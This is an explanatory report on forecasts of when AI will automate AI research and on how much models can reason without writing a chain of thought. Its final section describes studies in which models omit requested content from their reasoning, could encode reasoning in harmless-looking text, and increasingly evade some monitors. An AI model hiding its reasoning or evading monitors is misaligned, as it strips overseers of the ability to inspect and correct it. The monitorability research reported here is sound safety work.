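If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which would lower the factor of 1.7 to about 1.4. The acceleration would then be harder to sustain, because a company can't expand its data centres as quickly as it can put more AI agents to work. It would be no less real, though, since AI could still be the reason Anthropic bought the extra computing power.

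### What dates do the November methods give?

The November update by Lifland and colleagues uses several methods to forecast SAR, each with different assumptions.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | AI's research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
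| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Feedback from AI doing AI research, if software alone can sustain it | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

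The research taste method is the easiest to reproduce roughly. Suppose AI has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The best of about 1,000 researchers would be roughly three standard deviations above the median. AI would match that researcher in a year at the 2025 pace, or by about March 2027 at 1.9 times that pace. If AI started two standard deviations below the median, it would match them around the end of July 2027 at the faster pace.

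So the date depends heavily on how good AI's research taste is today. In August the AI Futures Project cited early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Agents have so far fallen short on less checkable work, such as designing evaluations or writing research papers.

The labour uplift method gives the latest date even though it relies on staff surveys, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too optimistic. They also think an exponential curve may be too cautious. The method also leaves out how automation speeds up later progress. The uplift-per-ECI-point method uses the same surveys and gives December 2027, or July if AI did almost no useful research a year ago and all of the acceleration came afterwards.

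Forecasts of automation levels depend as much on the assumed shape of the curve as on the data. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of research work rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve would pass 90% in about February 2027. Humans might still be supervising the work even at 100%.

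The filtered model is the most elaborate method and gives the earliest date. The forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In most of those runs, AI was already a good researcher by September, and research then sped up further. When the forecasters also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date for SAR moved later because the speedup grew more slowly between May and November in those runs.

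### How much do the methods confirm one another?

Six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is less persuasive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. The pace in the research taste method and the filter in the AI Futures Model both come from METR's assessment. The uplift figures come from Anthropic's staff, and the automation levels are also Anthropic's estimates. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to have some other cause, several of the dates will move later together.

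Google has reported no significant overall acceleration of its own research. The forecast requires only one company to reach SAR, so slower progress elsewhere wouldn't refute it, though that would be a reason to look for causes specific to Anthropic.

The filtered model also forecasts from a small fraction of its runs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November, so filtering discards over 96% of its runs. This is reasonable if the model is broadly right and only its settings were off. But if the model omits something, such as extra computing power for experiments, filtering can't correct the omission, and the forecast will attribute the effect to AI.

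METR's findings were evidence for faster progress, but they were also evidence against the model, because the model made them so unlikely. Suppose, for example, that someone had been 90% confident in the model and had given 10% to another explanation under which the findings would be 40% likely. Under the model, the findings were at most 4% likely. After seeing them, that person should consider the other explanation slightly more likely than the model (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, against 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036). Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

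Greenblatt was surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Mowshowitz himself had expected something close to what METR found. METR's team also saw evidence that its critics haven't seen, so its conclusions deserve real weight, but outsiders can't test the 80% that the forecast depends on.

### From AI research to other work

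The November update goes beyond SAR and gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate virtually all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. METR's findings therefore don't address the usual reason for expecting TED-AI much later, which is that AI will need data from other fields that better AI research may not provide.

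ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, estimates how much a similar bottleneck within AI research could matter. This variant of the AI Futures Model splits research taste into two skills. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can practise because the results come back as numbers. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects anything useful, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations a year, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, it arrives in February 2029.

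Davidson, whose simple model appears in the November update, is also more cautious than its forecasters. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he says the findings made him think it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. A moderate gain in capability seems to have greatly increased research labour, which seems to have sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strictest view of computing power as a bottleneck, but that a shortage could still appear later. His argument assumes that growth in computing power hasn't accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes for the computing power used in experiments.

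Another possible brake on AI progress is that some new methods help only in very large training runs, so researchers would find fewer useful ones if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is real but probably small, given how often companies seem to measure the gains from their methods. Even without an intelligence explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

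If METR's acceleration carried over to time horizons, it would also bring multi-year projects closer. The table starts from METR's time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and uses a 50% chance of success. It assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up in proportion to growth in scores on the capabilities index.

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
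| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 4.3 months | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| 1.4 times | 3.1 months | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 1.9 times | 2.3 months | October 2027 | January 2028 |

METR's published time horizons are closest to the middle row so far. They rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling every 3.4 months. Both measurements are uncertain, and the published figures leave out the unreleased models that METR studied at Anthropic.

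## What do other forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research between 2028 and 2032. Surveys tend to ask about a harder milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert on one regular panel expects that in 2050. None of the surveys described here asks when AI could carry out multi-year projects. Nearly all these forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but that record covers only a year or two and mostly tasks that a program can score.

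### Company predictions

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It didn't say how likely it was to meet this goal, and it will presumably judge for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did in September 2026 with its "automated research intern".

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In an earlier essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of such an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed on tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks". The definition of powerful AI doesn't mention multi-year projects, but an AI that met it could probably manage many of them.

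In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggested in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that Anthropic's prediction should count as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote desk jobs. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend then pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026.

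METR's estimates had passed both figures by May 2026, so this argument is weaker than it was. Greenblatt also worked out what Anthropic should expect to see along the way. By September 2026, research engineers would be working about five times as fast, and agents would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take people many months. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, well ahead of that schedule. Agents are far behind it on task length, at least at OpenAI, where they finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October.

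### Greenblatt's and Cotra's own dates

Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research moved later and then earlier, much like the AI Futures Project's. The first two rows below come from Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering).

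| Date of forecast | Chance by the start of 2029 | Longer-term forecast | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 | More reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 | No very large jump that year, even with GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | about 26% | Median of early 2031, for a slightly easier milestone | New models beat his expectations, and agents completed huge software tasks |

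The easier milestone is "AI R&D parity", which a company reaches when it would be better off losing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Those researchers might still contribute a good deal at that point.

In the April post, Greenblatt also came closer than anyone else here to giving a date for multi-year projects. He expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy and cheap to check and the work didn't require many new ideas. For a 90% chance, he expected the limit to be more like hours or days of human work.

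Agents do so well on these tasks because they can write their own tests and keep revising until the program passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt tried agents on two projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him and some reminders along the way, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

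This is how Greenblatt can expect agents to complete some multi-year software projects in 2026 but not expect AI research to be automated until 2031. Even the 2031 date may be based on an overestimate of today's agents. He thought their time horizon was two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's October figures suggest it is nearly 20 times shorter at 50% success.

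Cotra's medians were earlier. According to Redwood Research, she expected AI to reach a similar research milestone in early 2030 and to be able to take over the physical production behind AI, such as making chips, in mid-2032. She has a good record on short-term questions. She came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Both her dates and Greenblatt's are from before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cotra in November called the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that a naive extrapolation from it gives superintelligence within a year, but that isn't her median.

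### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls whether time horizon doublings speed up can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Thomas Kwa's version, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

Kwa's model follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so:

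speed-up of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half of the tasks doubles the output of the same staff, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. It then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (E) grows:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(E ÷ E₅₀)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly better AI turns into more automation. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% of tasks takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. In the model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year (5-fold from better methods and 2.6-fold from more computing power). At that pace, the 500,000-fold increase would take about five years. Automation speeds up progress, while harder problems and slower growth in computing power after 2029 slow it. The median simulation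 reaches 99% in 2032.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He deliberately chose several cautious assumptions, including that AI never does 100% of the tasks and that its progress doesn't speed up without more labour or computing power. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

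If Anthropic's staff are right about their 12-fold speed-up, the model's forecast already looks too slow. That speed-up would put f at about 92%, which the model reaches only around 2029 with its middle settings. Staff could easily be overestimating, though, and an AI that did 99% of research tasks might still leave people to decide which projects were worth starting.

### Surveys and prediction platforms

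The most useful regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. LEAP uses "expert" broadly. The 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. *Wave 2* also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

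LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

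The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. After including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century, the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is about 2057, though news reports could easily quote 2050.

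Asking when a panel will agree is a sensible way to settle a vague question, but that kind of question is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch report over a similarly framed question after the blogger titotal pointed out the error.

Other LEAP waves cover related subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on Wave 4, which was about how AI would affect AI research. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions. LEAP's closest question to multi-year projects is about when AI will succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks, and a work-year is 250 times as long.

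The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, but its questions were about who would have the most capable AI and who would govern it. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that the experts disagree about almost everything except that governments are failing to keep up.

Prediction platforms, where anyone can submit a forecast or place a bet, are not much more help. Around 2024, the forecast dates for AGI were 2033 on Metaculus and 2032 on Manifold, but those forecasts are too old to show what users expect now. Metaculus's main AGI question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so its date depends partly on robotics.

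### How accurate have they been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of his examples with others.

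| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40%, median in a survey | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks), end of 2025 | 62%, median in the same survey | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours, Cotra | about 40 hours for a September model |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours, LEAP experts | 3.1 hours by May, perhaps 7 by September |
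| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054, AI researchers | September 2026 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI, which found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. The large misses came mainly in 2026. The rows aren't independent. If reinforcement learning worked better than expected on problems with checkable answers, that alone would explain most of the misses.

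Cotra's forecast was out of date within two months. In mid-January 2026, she gave an 80% chance that the year-end figure would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had been estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours. That may prove too high, because going from 40 hours in September to 100 by the end of December would require doubling about every two and a half months.

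Todd blames his own early misses on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025. Many forecasters have already adjusted, which is a reason not to move everyone's current dates earlier just because their old ones were too late. Greenblatt's early 2025 forecast was wrong in the other direction, because he had thought very fast progress that year was quite plausible.

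Company leaders score much worse under a stricter rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, and the misses include one each by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, covered by Infobae, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September. For Anthropic's code, Amodei's forecast was therefore off by about a year, which the Ledger counts as a miss and Todd as a small error.

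When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, OpenAI's automated AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Greenblatt's median in April was at about the later end of that range. But nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that far ahead.

### What does a good record say about multi-year projects?

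An accurate record shows that a forecaster noticed the trend and trusted it, which counts somewhat in their favor. A forecaster who wrongly expected a slowdown in 2025 or 2026 is somewhat less credible about whether one will come in 2027.

However, all the questions in the table except the revenue one are about tasks with checkable answers. Multi-year projects also depend on skills such as choosing goals and learning from slow feedback. A person could have predicted every FrontierMath score correctly without having any idea when agents would have those skills. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes on short-term questions, as Todd did, because those questions are settled often enough. No forecast of multi-year autonomy has been settled yet.

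Forecasts about multi-year projects may be hard to settle. METR's longest tasks take only about a work week, and testing whether agents succeed half the time on three-year projects would require a good number of such projects and a fair way to judge the results. Forecasters will probably argue over individual examples, as they already do with large software ports.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Spending on AI has grown faster than they expected, but it has had no clear effect on the wider economy.

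### The case for later dates

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They expect adoption to take decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, when owners had redesigned whole factories around electricity.

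Adoption also affects how capable AI becomes. Some knowledge exists only inside organisations, and developers can't collect it until those organisations use AI for serious work. Adoption has to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took decades partly because safety limited how fast companies could put them on the road and gather data. Multi-year projects seem especially prone to such delays, because an agent might do three years' work in a month, but a company may still need years to learn whether a bridge is sound or whether customers will stay.

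Narayanan now concedes that AI can take over any well-understood task, but he still expects people to choose and coordinate the tasks. On his view, a long project would need a person in charge even if agents did nearly all of the work.

The best reply is that advanced AI could do much of the work of adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* points out that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they needed IT departments and specialist software. An AI that could do that work could connect itself to a company's systems and train the staff. But the post also says regulation is a very strong argument for a longer gap between AGI and its widespread use, and AI can't simply work through regulation faster.

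Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for hospitals, construction firms and government departments, and weakest for the AI companies, which build the agents, know how they work and can change their own procedures quickly. The AI Futures Project expects the first big effects inside those companies. Both views could be right for a while if agents run long projects at Anthropic or OpenAI years before most other employers allow it.

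### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The table puts the forecasts under the milestone they fit best. Dates are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | AI research | Nearly all desk work | Physical production for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | | early 2027 (prediction) | |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | 2032 | | |
| Cotra | by April 2026 | early 2030 | | mid-2032 |
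| Greenblatt | April 2026 | early 2031 | about mid-2034 | late 2034 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | | 2050, if before 2100 | |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 (goal) | | |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | |

Greenblatt's row shows how much the choice of milestone changes the date when one person's beliefs stay the same. His date for nearly all desk work is about three and a half years later than his date for AI research. By that estimate, the difference in milestones explains only about a seventh of the 23-year gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050. The dates in the AI research column span about five years, partly because the later dates come from older forecasts that don't take METR's November findings into account.

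Survey forecasts may depend more on wording than Greenblatt's do. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the median was 2116. Those two milestones should be close together, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents hadn't thought their answers through. The LEAP definition also refers to "every" occupation and limits cost, so its wording could have a similar effect.

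LEAP's questions about METR's time horizon are much less ambiguous, but the answers are still odd. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which means the next doubling or so would take around four years. The superforecasters said 2028, which also implies a sharp slowdown. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% time horizon is about 7 hours, agents had almost reached eight hours by September 2026.

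## How much can models work out without writing it down?

GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a person about half an hour without writing any reasoning first. In spring 2026, the limit for the best models was about three minutes. If the limit grew at the rate of the past seven years, models would not be able to solve problems that take a person a work-year this way until around 2040. But Astra's improvement was far greater than expected at that rate, so the rate may no longer hold.

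These figures are no-CoT time horizons, which are the time horizons of models prevented from writing any chain of thought. They matter for the second half of the forecast because they show how much thinking a model could do without leaving text for people to inspect.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) is the main study. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. The instructions for each benchmark told the model to answer at once, and the output format was restricted to leave no room for working. The headline results come from questions with very short answers, often a single token, because a model could do some of its working within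 a longer answer.

The study measured how much reasoning a question needs in two ways. One is the time an average person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. The researchers had timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, examples of real human times and asked it for estimates.

The other measure rates a question's difficulty by how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it, rather than by how long humans take. o3-mini tried each question eight times with its chain of thought switched on, and the successful attempt with the fewest reasoning tokens set the difficulty. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, but other models could rarely solve those without writing out their reasoning anyway.

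They then fitted the same S-shaped curve as METR and found where each model's success rate crosses 50%.

| | Human time | o3-mini's reasoning tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167 to 691) | 437 days (341 to 571) |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

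The interval for tokens is narrower partly because the study treats the token counts as exact but allows for errors in the human times.

The doubling time stayed roughly the same when the researchers left out any one model, used only questions with measured human times, or added the benchmarks with longer answers. It ranged from 246 to 387 days across separate subject areas. The three-minute estimate for GPT-5.5 is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under one minute to 62 minutes, because a model's horizon depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the average.

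With written reasoning allowed, METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, nearly three times as fast as without it. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4. Since then, most of the gains have come from reasoning in text, and much less from what models can do in a single forward pass.

### Why the true figure could be higher

Ward and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. Reasoning models seldom have to answer immediately, so the test is unfamiliar to them, and better instructions might improve their results. A model could also learn to encode its reasoning in text that looks harmless. The study wouldn't count this as unwritten reasoning, but a person reading the text would still miss it.

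A model's score without written reasoning seems to depend on the test setup. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later experiment by the same team, adding a meaningless list of numbers, from 1 up to 500, to each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to nearly 90%. Astra still wrote no reasoning, but the extra tokens presumably gave the network more places to do calculations before it had to answer. The list made little difference on several other benchmarks, and shorter lists lowered Astra's score on one of them.

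The estimate covers how much reasoning models could do without writing it down. In practice they may leave much less unwritten, since some models write out their reasoning even on questions where they don't need to.

Memorisation could instead make the estimate too high. If a model saw a competition problem and its answer during training, it may recall the answer without reasoning, but the test would still credit it with the 20 minutes a student needs. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall, so their headline number is an imperfect measure of reasoning. They included many questions that depend mainly on reasoning, and they have not released their own datasets publicly, so that developers don't train on them by accident. Withholding those datasets doesn't help with benchmarks that were already public. Growth was similar across subject areas, which is some reassurance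 because recall alone would probably help much more in some areas than in others.

### Astra's jump

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own version of this test on new models before their release. Its version uses only competition mathematics problems and also measures the problem length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI measured a no-CoT time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra in September, against 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that it had little time for the analysis and that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

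AISI published its wider findings on 2 December. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the new figures for how much models can work out without writing it down, measured by estimates of how long strong competition students would need. They are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six for the models tested before it.

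The September and December figures differ, but both imply a jump of about three doublings. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's in the first comparison and about 6.7 times as long as the best earlier model's in the second.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than its predecessors with reasoning switched off, including on tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number and so can't write out any working in its answer. The company does not currently plan to offer this mode to customers.

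### Do the two studies agree?

The estimates of three minutes for GPT-5.5 and 40 minutes for Astra come from different tests, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a growth rate. Ward and colleagues average over many kinds of question, while AISI uses only mathematics, and a model's horizon varies enormously between subjects. On the team's own benchmarks, Astra's horizon ranged from about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to more than two hours on spotting sabotage in records of another AI system's actions.

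The studies' time estimates also refer to different kinds of people. A strong competition student might solve a problem in ten minutes that takes an average person an hour, if that person can solve it at all. So the same problem would count as much longer in the study by Ward and colleagues than in AISI's.

The best way to avoid this problem is to compare both models on the same questions. In September, Ward's team tested Astra on 37 of their benchmarks, told it to "Emit the final answer as the very first token", and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning.

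| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of references | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exam questions, written answers | 69% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

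Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tasks. Many of the largest gains were on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of up to ten references. Gains were smaller on exam questions and crosswords, where a good memory helps most. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole jump, though Astra's training data could have included some of the public pattern puzzles.

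Converting these scores into minutes is harder because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. With so few failures, the fitted horizon is unreliable, as it is for METR's older tasks. The direct fit gives 2.5 hours, but resampling the data gives no meaningful upper limit.

To get a usable number, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the estimate is around 40 minutes. A commenter asked what justified the assumption, since the fitted curve didn't predict such failures. The team replied that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles.

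The assumption clearly affects the answer, but the jump doesn't depend on it. When the team instead removed every benchmark on which Astra's results were too uniform to fit, Astra's horizon was still about nine minutes. That is probably an underestimate, because the removed benchmarks mostly covered Astra's best subjects. The team's overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, close to AISI's figures.

### Has the old trend broken?

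The data from Ward and colleagues end in April 2026, about five months before Astra's release. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon should have grown from three minutes to about four by the release. Even doubling every 167 days, the fast end of their interval, would have given less than six minutes. The team's guess of 15 to 40 minutes is roughly what the 373-day trend had predicted for 2029 or 2030.

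Part of the difference may come from the test. Astra got new instructions that were better at drawing out quick answers, and GPT-5.5's three-minute figure is uncertain. But errors in the human times or an odd choice of benchmarks would affect both models in much the same way, so they couldn't explain why Astra scored so much higher on the same questions.

Astra is well above the old trend line, but one model isn't enough to establish a new growth rate. Astra reportedly has an unusual architecture, and if that accounts for most of the gain, progress could return to its earlier pace from a higher starting point.

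Other evidence suggests that the gains may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also found a strong correlation between pretraining loss and the ability to reason without writing, and wants every leading company to publish its own data on it.

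The connection makes sense, because pretraining loss and no-CoT tests both measure what a network can work out before it writes the next token. It might also help explain why this year's sharp fall in OpenAI's loss hasn't shown up in general capability indices, where models can write out their reasoning. If lower loss mainly improves unwritten reasoning, the gains should appear first in no-CoT tests. But if the fall came from a one-time backlog of improvements, those gains should slow as the fall in loss does.

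### Leaving things out on request

A model that needs less writing to solve a problem also has more freedom over what it writes. AISI tested this by telling models to leave specified content out of their chain of thought. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had great difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

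In AISI's September tests, Astra followed instructions about its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra too did much worse over longer stretches.

This is a recent change. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which tests whether models can follow instructions about how they write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. According to the Astra system card, when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

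In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. It could do this because the question only required a fact it could recall in a forward pass. OpenAI found that its models' control over their reasoning rose with their ability to answer without a chain of thought, and it has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

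AISI and OpenAI also found that newer models could evade some monitors more often than older ones, but monitoring was still useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

### How far is that from a work-year?

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 minutes, which is 40,000 times GPT-5.5's three minutes (15.3 doublings) and 3,000 times Astra's 40 minutes (11.6 doublings). The table shows when a model could do a work-year of reasoning without writing it down, with a 50% chance of success, at four growth rates. The three slower rates are the central estimate and the two ends of the interval from Ward and colleagues, and the fastest is METR's rate for agents that do write.

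| Start | Every 131 days | Every 167 days | Every 373 days | Every 691 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes, April 2026 | autumn 2031 | spring 2033 | late 2041 | 2055 |
| 40 minutes, September 2026 | autumn 2030 | end of 2031 | summer 2038 | 2048 |

Astra's jump moves the central date more than three years earlier, but that date is still over a decade away. Reaching three-year projects would take another 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months at the central rate.

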